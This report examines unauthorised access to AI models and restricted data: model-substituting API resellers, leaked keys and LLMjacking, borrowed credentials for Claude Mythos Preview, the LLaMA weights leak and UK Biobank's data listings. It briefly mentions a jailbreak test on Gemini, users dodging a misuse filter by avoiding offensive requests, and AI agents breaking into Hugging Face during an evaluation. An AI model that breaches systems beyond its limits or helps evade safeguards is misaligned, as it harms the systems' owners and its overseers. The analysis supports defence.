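Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, were the first to systematically audit these services, which they call shadow APIs. Among papers accepted at two major AI conferences in 2024, they found 92 projects whose code called a commercial language model, and 21 of these used at least one shadow API. They then searched public code for the addresses these projects used and identified 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed.

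The study checked all 17 services only for things such as registration and disclosure. It then measured answers at three of them, labelled A, E and H, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. Each offered eight models, for a total of 24 endpoints. The study tested no Claude model, and the researchers explicitly decline to extend the results to the other 14 services. Qian writes that the researchers audited 17 services, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* repeats this, but the tests of answers covered only three.

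To identify the model behind each endpoint, the team sent the endpoint a fixed set of questions and compared its answers with those of 60 known models. This method, called fingerprinting, finds the closest match and measures how close it is. The table shows the closest match for each endpoint.

| Model ordered | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | As ordered | Qwen2.5-7B |
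| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | As ordered |
| GPT-5-mini | As ordered, but distant | As ordered | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | As ordered |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | As ordered, but distant | As ordered | As ordered |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | As ordered | As ordered | As ordered |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An older DeepSeek-V3 | As ordered, but distant | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | As ordered | DeepSeek-Chat |

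Eleven of the 24 endpoints, or about 46 per cent, matched the wrong model. Three more matched the right one, but at a suspicious distance. In a trial with six endpoints whose models the team knew, the method wrongly flagged an honest endpoint 3 per cent of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

Some of the mismatches do not look like fraud, however. In four of the eleven, the closest match was a model that officially costs more than the one ordered, which a cheating reseller would have no reason to supply. The two GPT-5 endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, which is implausibly high for a model that small. These endpoints may have run a model missing from the library, or switched between several models. The team treats a match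 as evidence of substitution, not proof, and makes no claim about the operators' intent.

A separate statistical test checked whether the services' answers could have come from the same source as the official models' answers. They differed significantly in 40 of 66 comparisons. Passing both tests does not guarantee that a service performs as well as the official model. Service A's Gemini-2.5-pro matched the right fingerprint and passed the statistical test on the mathematics competition, but scored 40 percentage points below the official model there.

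In the audit's most quoted result, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82 per cent on questions from a medical licensing exam when accessed through Google, and about 37 per cent through each of three resellers. All three resellers' endpoints had matched Gemini-2.5-flash in the fingerprint test, although news reports present the gap as evidence of model swapping. The team suggests that the resellers ran the genuine model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. Answers cut off before the final choice would also produce low scores. The three services are run separately, but their scores fell by almost exactly the same amount, which suggests a common cause, such as a shared supplier or setting.

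The measurements date from September to December 2025 and may be out of date, because a reseller can change its supplier quickly. The team also found the services through academic code, so it may have missed those that mainly serve companies or hobbyists.

### What buyers and science lose

A reseller's customers have little recourse. Individuals who did not properly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had closed by the time the team wrote up its results. Price did not predict how far accuracy fell, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a modest link. Buyers also send their source code and private documents to an operator they cannot identify, and Qian reports warnings of fraud and blackmail based on leaked prompts.

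Researchers who buy access through a reseller may publish results about the wrong model. In one test, the team used a known trick to get Gemini-2.5-flash to answer harmful requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the official model's answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness, and the resellers' scored about 0.67. A safety study that used one of these resellers would have made Google's model look safer than it was. Readers could not have spotted the error, because the paper would have named Gemini-2.5-flash.

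As an illustration, the team calculates that repeating the experiments in 30 per cent of the 187 papers would directly cost $115,000 to $140,000. This is a small sum for a research field, but it excludes later work that relied on a wrong result. The team has contacted researchers whose papers were affected but does not accuse them of misconduct, since no rule required them to verify an endpoint.

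### Do regional blocks create the demand?

Many of those researchers had no official way to buy access. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sells in China, and most of the researchers who wrote the 187 papers work at institutions in places with such restrictions. According to the WIRED article, OpenAI's models are easier to reach from China than Claude because Anthropic is more aggressive in banning accounts it suspects people in China control. Users there often report losing Claude accounts without warning, and resellers offer them steadier access.

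In September 2025, Anthropic extended its block to companies outside China. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* bars organisations controlled through ownership from places where it does not sell, wherever they operate. This includes any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such places. A Singapore firm with a Beijing parent therefore cannot be a customer, even if all its staff live in Singapore. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that their subsidiaries could use Claude for military purposes or distillation. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called it the first public move of its kind by a major American AI company and said it could affect revenue by hundreds of millions.

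The rule is hard to enforce. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* cites a report that Ant, the Chinese financial technology company, gave employees corporate Claude accounts through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity. Large companies can get access through foreign subsidiaries and cloud contracts, but a student or a five-person startup cannot and is more likely to turn to a reseller.

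Qian compares the trade to the market for censorship-evading software that developed in response to China's internet controls. In her view, blocking access creates a business for anyone who can make access easier. A reader commented on ChinaTalk that demand also moves to channels whose operators are less accountable and have more incentive to sell logs.

Regional blocks explain only part of the demand, though. Willison lists cheap tokens as a separate motive from avoiding geographic restrictions, and brokers also approach founders who already hold Anthropic credits. All three audited resellers sold DeepSeek's models, which Chinese customers can buy directly, and one charged five times the official price. Even if Anthropic opened sales in China, customers who now pay 14 cents on the dollar would have a strong reason to stay with their reseller.

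People in China need an intermediary because of the block, and free credits, flat-rate plans and fraud let the intermediary undercut the provider. Many people in the blocked region therefore pay less than official customers do, but they lose privacy, reliability and certainty about which model they are using. These losses affect students and small firms more than AI labs, which can test what they buy and spread their work over several suppliers.

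Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers use official access wherever they can get it. They advise those who cannot to test a reseller's endpoint before and during a study and to disclose its address in the paper. They also suggest that co-authors in permitted countries run the queries, and they ask providers to offer academic prices and sponsored access within the limits of export controls. Such schemes would help researchers affected by the blocks, but a provider would still have to distinguish an independent university group from one working for a company it excludes.

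## What happens when the account is real but someone else is using it?

A provider can identify a customer correctly at sign-up and still not know who is using the account a month later. Suppose it checks a bank's registration and the passport of the employee who signs the contract, and a stranger later copies the bank's API key. Stricter sign-up checks wouldn't help here, because the bank would pass them. They can also make the key more attractive to steal, since providers often give well-vetted customers higher limits and access to stronger models.

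MITRE treats leaked keys and stolen passwords together, but for defence it helps to separate four cases, because the owner's knowledge and interests differ.

| How someone else gets in | Does the owner know? | Who bears the cost? | Who is likely to notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key leaks, often in published code | Usually not | The owner | The owner, from the bill |
| Someone steals a password | Usually not | The owner | The owner, from odd sign-ins or the bill |
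| The owner shares or rents out the account | Yes | The user, who pays the owner | Only the provider |
| An insider or contractor misuses access | The employer does not | The employer or the provider | The employer, if it looks |

The victim of a leak or theft will usually help the provider stop the misuse. Someone who rents an account to a reseller won't report anything, because they want the arrangement to continue. Insider misuse is difficult to deal with because the person has permission to sign in, though not on behalf of friends.

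People with proper access sometimes expose it to strangers. In May 2026 Krebs on Security, a security news site, reported that a contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had kept a public code repository containing credentials for highly privileged accounts on Amazon's government cloud. A year earlier the site had reported that an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency leaked an API key for xAI.

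Criminals steal passwords in bulk. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, one password-stealing program infected more than 394,000 Windows computers between March and May 2025. In February 2026, Microsoft and police disrupted a phishing service that could get past multi-factor sign-in, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code. The service had affected an estimated 96,000 victims since 2023. Microsoft does not say how many of the stolen passwords belonged to AI accounts.

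### How many AI keys leak?

The most detailed counts come from GitGuardian, which sells software for finding exposed credentials. It searches public commits (saved changes to code) on the code-hosting site GitHub for "secrets", such as keys and passwords, that programmers have written into the code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28,649,024 new secrets in 2025, up 34 per cent from the year before. Security Ledger (2026) reported that about 1.27 million of these were linked to AI services, up 81 per cent, which implies roughly 700,000 in 2024.

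Part of the cause is bad instructions. Many developers now connect models to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and popular setup guides for this standard tell them to put keys directly into configuration files. GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct secrets in MCP-related files on GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid.

If that validity rate, just under 9 per cent, held for all 1.27 million secrets, only a little over 100,000 would work, though the rate may be higher or lower for secrets in other kinds of file. Many would not give access to a model anyway. HackerNoobTips' *AI Coding Tools Are Doubling Secret Leak Rates*, which relays GitGuardian's figures, notes that the category includes credentials for storage and other supporting services, and that these leaked five times faster than the model providers' own keys.

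In other ways the count is too low, because it covers only public code on one site. daily.dev's *GitGuardian reports an 81% surge of AI service leaks* cites GitGuardian's finding that companies' internal repositories are six times more likely than public ones to contain secrets. Phone apps leak keys too. Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, says in its alert *Thousands of Publicly Exposed Google Cloud API Keys Risk Unauthorized Access* that the security firm Quokka found more than 35,000 exposed Google keys across over 250,000 Android apps.

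GitGuardian also found secrets in 3.2 per cent of commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against 1.5 per cent of all public commits. It cautions against treating the difference as simply a failure of the tool. People new to programming may use such tools more and also know less about handling keys, which could explain some of the difference.

### What can a stolen key cost in a day?

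ThaiCERT describes a Google Cloud customer who reported charges of $82,314 on a stolen key over 11 and 12 February 2026. The customer normally paid about $180 a month. The charges averaged $41,157 a day, nearly 7,000 times the usual $6.

This is one person's account on the discussion site Reddit, but the sum is plausible. A day's bill is

C = R × (n_in × p_in + n_out × p_out),

where R is the number of requests, n_in and n_out are the tokens sent and received in each, and p_in and p_out are the prices per token. As an illustration, take a model that costs $5 per million tokens sent and $25 per million received. A programming request that sends 20,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back costs 10 cents plus 2.5 cents. To reach $41,157, a thief would need about 329,000 such requests in a day, or just under four a second. No individual types that fast, but 3,300 customers of a reseller would generate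 as many if each made 100 requests.

A cheaper model or a low rate limit would reduce the bill proportionally. The owner's past spending does not by itself limit the bill, because a request costs the same whether the account normally spends $180 a month or $180,000.

### LLMjacking and Storm-2139

A thief can sell access to a stolen API key. Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* uses the term LLMjacking for hijacking large language models through stolen API keys. Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that did this with the company's Azure OpenAI Service, which gives cloud customers access to OpenAI's models.

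Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the network collected customers' credentials exposed in public sources. They used the credentials to enter a generative AI service, altered what it would produce, and resold the access with instructions for making prohibited images. Some members wrote the software, others ran it as a paid service with several tiers, and users produced the images, many of them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

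Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and alleged that the group had made thousands of harmful images. It also described seven users, three of whom had apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's rules, which suggests that some customers wanted a good model without paying the official price. One defendant allegedly held what looked like stolen Google keys, so Microsoft's customers were probably not the only victims.

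Microsoft brought claims under US laws on computer intrusion, copyright, trademarks and racketeering. Permission is a simpler question in its case than in a dispute over distillation or a rented account, because the owners of the stolen keys plainly never agreed to the use.

The court acted quickly, authorising Microsoft by 10 January 2025 to seize a website central to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft says the seizure and the unsealing of the case led some members to turn on one another, and suspected members wrote to its lawyers to blame others. One such email, whose sender had an obvious motive to exaggerate, alleged that a single relay had more than 3,500 users.

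The outcome is less clear. Microsoft dropped its claims against an Illinois resident to avoid complicating any criminal case, and in February 2025 it said it was preparing referrals to police in several countries. As of mid-2026, its list of past operations recorded no arrest or final judgment for Storm-2139. The list includes arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for other schemes, so Microsoft would probably have listed any arrests or judgments in this case too.

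Microsoft also says that it cut off the group's revenue, but it gives no figures for thefts of AI access before and after the seizure. It did publish a figure for a separate action in 2023 against a seller of fraudulent Microsoft accounts, when seizures and detection together reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60 per cent. Without a comparable figure for Storm-2139, the seizure shows that a court can shut down one seller, but not whether thefts fell. Keys were still leaking in growing numbers the year after Microsoft sued, so a new seller would have had plenty of them to sell.

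### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic gave access to the launch partners of Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other organisations. It wanted defenders to be able to repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool.

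SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 21 April that a small group from a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day it was announced. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group got in using that person's credentials, along with information leaked from another company.

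If Bloomberg's dates are right, the access lasted at least two weeks. The group still had it when the report appeared (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*).

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic’s Mythos AI System* notes that the company had not confirmed how broad the access was or how long it lasted. Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of its investigation.

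Bloomberg relied on an anonymous source familiar with the matter, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is strong evidence that the group could use the model that day. The claims that the group had avoided cybersecurity work and could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models depend on that source.

The group reportedly avoided offensive tasks to escape detection. A stranger doing ordinary work on a contractor's account looks a lot like the contractor, and a filter that screens for dangerous requests cannot catch an unauthorized user who makes only harmless ones.

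David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, told Fortune that such a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. If each of N people independently has a probability p of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a thousand, the chance is about 5 per cent for 50 people and 86 per cent for 2,000. This value of p is invented, but the chance also rises with N for other values, and a list of about 50 organisations may cover a very large number of people.

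In this case, though, the reported route was through an evaluation contractor, not one of the defenders Anthropic had chosen, so a shorter list of partners might have made no difference.

Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, since a random forum had. That is a guess, because the forum happened to have a member with inside access. In June a source told the news site Semafor that the White House had restricted exports of two newer Anthropic models partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed one of them, Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) treated the suspicion as unconfirmed.

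### Which controls have evidence behind them?

The best data is on secret scanning, in which software can recognise the format of many keys and warn the owner or the issuing company soon after they appear in public. GitGuardian's counts show that it finds a huge number of leaks. Getting someone to act on the warning is harder. Of the valid secrets that leaked in 2022, 64 per cent still worked in 2026. Some owners probably delete the key from the current code and think that is enough, although earlier versions still contain it. Others may fear that cancelling the key will break a program that depends on it.

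The issuer can cancel a key without waiting for the owner. Google says it now detects leaked keys and blocks them from its Gemini models, but ThaiCERT's alert gives no success rate.

Short-lived keys make cancellation automatic. A program obtains a key that expires after, say, an hour and requests another when it needs one, so an old key found in published code is useless. Nobody in this literature has measured how far this reduces the theft of AI access, but the 64 per cent figure is good indirect evidence, because expiry would have disabled all of those secrets years ago. Short-lived keys offer less protection against an intruder who remains on the owner's computer and can request new keys as the program does.

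A narrowly scoped key works only for the services, models or machines that its owner has listed. New Google Cloud keys are "Unrestricted" by default, so they work for every service enabled in the same project. If a developer makes a key for another service and a colleague then enables Gemini, anyone who has the key can run up Gemini charges. In the Mythos case, if the group had to find the model for itself, Anthropic may never have assigned the contractor to it. In that case, a credential limited to assigned models would not have given the group access.

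A $200 monthly spending cap would have stopped the theft in the Reddit report after about seven minutes, at a rate of about $29 a minute if the charges ran evenly. It would also have stopped the owner's service for the rest of the month, which is why a company with unpredictable demand may set a high cap or none. The cap must block requests, since an alert at three in the morning does little to stop a theft. A cap also limits only the financial loss, and the researcher Joe Leon warned that someone with a valid Google key could also read uploaded files and cached data.

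Sign-in that resists phishing is the strongest protection against stolen passwords. A code from a phone can fail because a victim who types a password into a fake page will often type the code there too. With a passkey or a physical security key, the device signs a challenge tied to the real website's address, so a fake site gets nothing it can use. Google said in 2018 that it had confirmed no takeovers of employees' work accounts since it began to require physical keys the year before. This is encouraging, but it comes from one unusually capable company. The method protects the page where a customer creates API keys, but not a key that has already leaked, because a program can use that key without anyone signing in.

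Promptly removing departed employees' access makes sense, but published work on AI accounts has not measured how well it works. Closing a former employee's login also doesn't disable a key they shared with colleagues. If twenty programmers shared a key, the one who left may still have a copy, so the firm has to replace it for the other nineteen. Giving each person separate credentials avoids this problem and lets the firm see in its cloud logs whose credentials someone used.

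IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports that its security advisers responded to the incident by urging closer scrutiny of AI vendors, but it offers no evidence on how much this helps. A provider can ask who at the vendor holds credentials and how fast the vendor revokes them when people leave, but a vendor that answers honestly may still employ someone who lets friends in. The provider has more control over the credentials themselves. It can issue them to named people and restrict them to the models under evaluation, a restriction its own servers can enforce without relying on the vendor's security.

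## How are restricted datasets and downloadable models guarded?

If a stranger is using a contractor's account, the company that runs the model can cancel the credential and block any further requests. The holder of a dataset or a downloadable model usually hands over a copy, and closing the account doesn't take that copy back. The holder therefore has to decide whom to trust before seeing how they behave.

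### An email address and a box to tick

The weakest controls only require users to identify themselves and accept terms. Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models and 1.5 million datasets, and an owner can restrict any of them by turning on access requests. According to Hugging Face's *Gated datasets*, these requests are approved automatically by default. A signed-in user clicks a button that shares their username and email address with the owner, and can then download the files immediately. The owner can add questions about the user's company, country or purpose, but with automatic approval nobody reads the answers before the user gets access.

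The owner can also download a list of applicants with their names, email addresses and request times. The name is whatever the user entered on Hugging Face, so the owner learns only that someone with a certain email address requested the file.

Asking users to identify themselves is enough for some purposes. CLEAR Global, a non-profit that collects voice recordings in many languages, says in *8.1 Sharing data on Hugging Face and platform access* that it gates some datasets to keep track of who uses them and to be accountable to the communities that recorded them. Most of those users have no reason to lie, but someone who wants to hide loses very little by giving a false name.

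With manual approval, the owner reads each request and accepts or rejects it. The owner decides how much proof to require, and may only glance at the form. Hugging Face grants access to individuals, not organisations, so each member of a team has to apply. The owner can withdraw approval at any time without notice.

Applicants can find the decisions hard to understand. In a forum thread, *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user described being refused a Meta model on Hugging Face after getting the same model from Meta's own site, so the refusal did not keep the model from that user. Another user replied that Meta's staff make the decisions and Hugging Face does not normally intervene.

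Any access control also depends on the security of the platform that runs it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.

### How LLaMA got out

In February 2023, Meta offered researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It approved applications case by case and required researchers to accept a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on an anonymous message board. The files spread through peer-to-peer sharing, in which users download pieces from one another and no central server holds the only copy.

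Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not remove those on private computers. It kept approving researchers and acknowledged that some people had tried to get round the approval process. In June, two US senators wrote to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticising what they saw as weak safeguards on the release. By then hobbyists and academics were running and modifying the leaked models on their own machines.

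In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Users still had to fill in a form and accept terms, but they no longer had to be researchers. Mistral AI, a French company co-founded by two of LLaMA's developers, published its first model that September and did not require users to apply for access. OpenAI and Anthropic still kept their strongest models on their own servers.

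Meta wanted other companies to build on its models, so the leak does not fully explain its change of policy. But the leak showed that vetting applicants could not keep a popular model's weights within a research community for even two weeks.

### Training and a signature

Holders of medical records ask applicants for more. PhysioNet, a repository run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distributes MIMIC, a collection of patient records from a Boston hospital. The hospital's researchers have de-identified the records by removing names and other direct identifiers.

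PhysioNet calls its process credentialed access. Applicants give their name, their institution and a reference, normally a supervisor if the applicant is a student. PhysioNet's staff review the application and may contact the reference. Applicants must also complete a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement not to share the data or try to identify patients. The process relies more on applicants' professional ties than on identity documents.

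A researcher who breaks the agreement could lose access to data their career depends on, which is a much stronger deterrent than losing a free account. The course helps keep honest researchers from leaking data without realising it. In 2023, PhysioNet warned users that the agreement forbids sending its restricted data to outside companies through services such as ChatGPT. A researcher who pastes a few patients' records into ChatGPT to get help with code has shared them with a third party.

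But approved users still download the files, and PhysioNet can't see what they do with them afterwards.

### Analysing data without taking it away

The strictest arrangement keeps the data on computers the holder controls. Researchers sign in, run their analyses there and take away only the results. If the holder suspends an account, the user should have no individual records, so the holder keeps much of the control that a company has over a hosted model.

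UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, has moved towards this arrangement in stages. From 2012 it let approved researchers download de-identified data. In 2021 it opened a cloud platform to all its researchers, mainly because whole genome sequences were too large to download, and in 2024 it made the platform the default for almost everything.

According to a report by its Oversight Committee (UK Biobank, 2026), UK Biobank's staff confirm that an institution has a record of health research and is not in a country under sanctions, and they look into each researcher's background. The institution signs a contract that forbids passing the data on. According to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data*, UK Biobank itself decides who gets access under a broad ethics approval, so researchers do not need separate ethics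 approval for each project.

The charity follows a framework called the Five Safes, which covers data, projects, people, settings and outputs. For outputs, it reviewed researchers' publications but did not inspect the files they took off the platform. It had blocked downloads of its own data files in August 2024, but researchers could still download results, and the platform did not check whether a file labelled as results contained participants' records.

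### The listings of April 2026

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. The charity's monitoring had missed it. Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most sellers were offering either help with analysis or statistics that were already public. Three listings appeared to offer records of individual participants, and one covered all 500,000 participants.

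UK Biobank could link a data sample, or even a screenshot, to an approved project by comparing the participants' coded identifiers with its own records. This did not identify the person who took the data, so the charity had to ask the hospitals.

The lead researcher at the Second Xiangya Hospital said a postgraduate not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's credentials. At Tongji Hospital, the lead researcher said a temporary employee had gained access through a registered researcher's account. The third case remained unexplained in June. Identifiers in the seller's screenshot came from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset the hospital later obtained from the seller came from a project at a hospital in Shanghai.

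If the hospitals' accounts are right, two of the three cases involved borrowed credentials, and stricter vetting of the registered researchers would probably not have prevented them. UK Biobank had already introduced multi-factor sign-in, but that offers little protection if a colleague passes on the code. It is unclear from the report whether the researchers lent their accounts or had their credentials taken. The hospitals had an interest in blaming someone outside the approved team, and UK Biobank says it could not independently verify their explanations.

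Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. But a contractor working for the charity obtained real participant records linked to one of the listings. UK Biobank banned four hospitals and, on 23 April, closed the platform to everyone. The UK's data protection regulator began a criminal inquiry into whether a third party had committed an offence.

The charity told 28,582 researchers about the closure. If each of them independently had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of misusing the data or letting someone else in, the chance of at least one incident would be about 94 per cent, by the formula used earlier for Mythos. The one-in-ten-thousand figure is invented, but a data holder with this many users can't rely on approval alone.

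UK Biobank will therefore inspect files before they leave the platform, first by hand and later with software. It says an incident like this one "should no longer be possible" once the checks are in place. That is probably too confident. A checker can easily spot a table with one row per participant, but according to the same report, an AI model trained on participants' data may later reproduce some of it. A trained model is a legitimate research result, and opening the file doesn't show whose records the model can reproduce.

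### Copies already outside

Closing the platform did not remove copies that had already been downloaded. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download UK Biobank data before the 2024 change, and about 700 institutions with expired agreements have not confirmed that they deleted it. Some have probably deleted the files and ignored the reminders. UK Biobank plans to use its contractual right to audit them, but an auditor is unlikely to find a forgotten copy on a former student's laptop.

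Approved researchers have also published data by accident. Journals often require authors to share their analysis code, and some researchers have uploaded participants' data with it. UK Biobank said this had happened in "a small proportion of cases". In *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*, medConfidential, a group that campaigns for the privacy of medical records, counts more than 500 incidents and criticises UK Biobank's review for excluding them. The criticism is largely fair, because the review committee neither counts nor investigates the incidents, though it discusses accidental uploads and recommends removing the downloaded copies that make them possible.

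The harm these copies can do depends on whether someone can identify the people in them. In March, the Guardian apparently identified one participant in another leaked dataset and could see that person's extensive hospital diagnoses, according to Health Tech World's *UK private health records advertised for sale on Alibaba, government confirms*. UK Biobank says the participant actively cooperated and that it knows of no participant being identified without such help.

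Identifying a volunteer who cooperates is easier than identifying a stranger, so the Guardian's test shows that identification is possible but not how often it would succeed. The lack of other known cases is weak evidence of safety, because anyone who privately identified a participant would have no reason to tell UK Biobank. The committee admits that hard evidence on the risk is scarce and wants new research that accounts for recent AI models.

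### Excluding countries or restricting dangerous data

Some funders now restrict access to data by country. In April 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, the country's main public funder of medical research, barred institutions in "countries of concern" from its controlled-access data repositories, which hold genetic and health data on individuals. The countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela.

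A rule based on an institution's location is simple to apply. It reduces the number of people in the restricted countries who have accounts to lend, and it addresses the concern that a government could compel a local hospital to hand over data. But it excludes careful researchers along with careless ones, and it does not stop someone abroad from using an American colleague's login.

UK Biobank's chief executive, Collins, said in *UKB-RAP* (2026) that the charity would reopen access only to researchers and institutions that were up to date with training, annual reports and deletion of old data. A British minister promised new guidance on controlling research data in a statement recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd April 2026* (2026). In July the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) set expectations for how approved users get access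 to such data.

Inoue (2026) argues in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* that holders should keep supervising users after approving them, and that institutions should answer for what later happens to the data. The Xianyu cases support this, since the projects involved had all passed review. Such supervision is much easier on a platform, where the holder can at least see activity, than with downloaded files.

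For data on dangerous pathogens, the main concern is misuse rather than privacy. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, published the weights of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. The institute had excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data. This protection is limited because people who download the model can train it further on the excluded data.

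Some biosecurity researchers therefore want to control the data as well. A group writing in *Science* in February 2026 proposed sorting pathogen data into levels, like the biosafety levels for laboratories. Most biological data would remain open. The strictest controls would cover new data that could help a model predict traits such as how easily a virus spreads. The proposal could do little about data that is already public, so its value depends on how much future models will need data from new experiments.

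### The objection from open science

Supporters of open science object that access controls mostly burden honest people. Researchers need one another's data to check published results and combine studies, and volunteers gave UK Biobank their data so that scientists would use it. Nature's *Open data is key to genomics research* (2026) argues for openness, provided that data holders can keep the information safe.

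UK Biobank's closure shows how large the burden can be. In April the charity told researchers it expected to reopen in early May. It later aimed for September, and said users would not be able to download results at first. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported on 13 November that the platform had passed an independent security review but was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies controlling national health data. By December the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) was inviting researchers to a session on the staged reopening. UK Biobank had also stopped taking applications for new projects.

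Thousands of people who had done nothing wrong therefore lost access for more than six months. Some told the charity they risked missing thesis deadlines or milestones their funding depended on. Checking every output by hand would also be expensive. UK Biobank estimates it would take more than 80 full-time staff.

By 22 May, 158 of the about 425,000 participants whom the charity could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing, which is fewer than one in 2,500. These early figures give only weak support to the usual argument that volunteers will stop contributing if data holders fail to protect them, although they don't count people who may now refuse to join a future study.

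Data holders can protect some data more strictly than the rest. They can publish summary statistics openly, as many genetic studies already do, and keep individual records on a controlled platform. Weeks of vetting would do more harm than a leak if the data were only harmless recordings. The delay is easier to justify for half a million people's medical histories, because nobody can undo a leak. With reliable checks on what leaves the platform, UK Biobank could approve more researchers than it did when each of them took away a copy.

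## What does an identity check prove?

An AI provider, like UK Biobank, can check an applicant carefully and still not know who will use the account. A check links an account to something the customer controls, such as a mailbox, a phone or a passport, and the provider has to infer the rest.

### From a mailbox to a registered company

In an email check, the provider sends a link or a code, and a correct response shows that the applicant can read that mailbox. Anyone can open a free mailbox under any name, so passing the check is almost no evidence of who the applicant is. A phone check works the same way with a text message. Phone numbers cost money, which makes the check harder to pass in bulk. In countries where shops must see identification to sell a SIM card, the number is also registered to a named person, although usually only the phone company knows the name.

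The bank that issued a payment card normally identified the cardholder when it opened the account. The provider learns that the card works and which country it was issued in, but not whether the person typing the number is the cardholder. The provider estimates the user's location from the network address, which belongs to the last machine that forwarded the traffic. That machine may be a relay in another country.

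In a document check, the applicant photographs a passport or driving licence and takes a live selfie. Software or a reviewer looks for signs of forgery and compares the two faces. A business check compares a company's name, address and registration number with official records.

| Check | What it links the account to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Email code | A mailbox | Who reads it, and how many others they have |
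| Text message | A phone number on one day | Who holds the number later |
| Payment card | A bank's customer | Whether the cardholder agreed |
| Network address | The last machine on the route | Where the person is |
| Document and selfie | A named person who took part in the check | Whom that person is acting for |
| Business registration | A legal entity | Who owns and controls it |

A customer who passed all six checks could still be planning to misuse the model, working for an excluded company or about to hand the password to somebody else. Providers can ask customers what they plan to use the model for, but they have only the customer's word for it.

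A genuine document may also omit information a provider needs. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* made this point in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. Most US states don't print citizenship on driving licences, and foreigners living in the US on a visa can get these licences.

### Levels of assurance

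The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4) on how thoroughly federal agencies should check people's identities online. Companies can also use them voluntarily. The volume on identity proofing (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into three steps. An organisation first collects enough information to single out one person (resolution). It then confirms that the documents are genuine and the details accurate (validation). Finally, it confirms that the applicant is the person the documents belong to (verification).

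NIST grades identity evidence as fair, strong or superior. An account with a bank or phone company that identified its customer can count as fair. Strong evidence, such as a driving licence, has a photo of the holder's face and comes from an issuer under public oversight. Superior evidence, such as a passport with a chip, also has a digital signature that a computer can check. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* sets out how much evidence each identity assurance level (IAL) requires.

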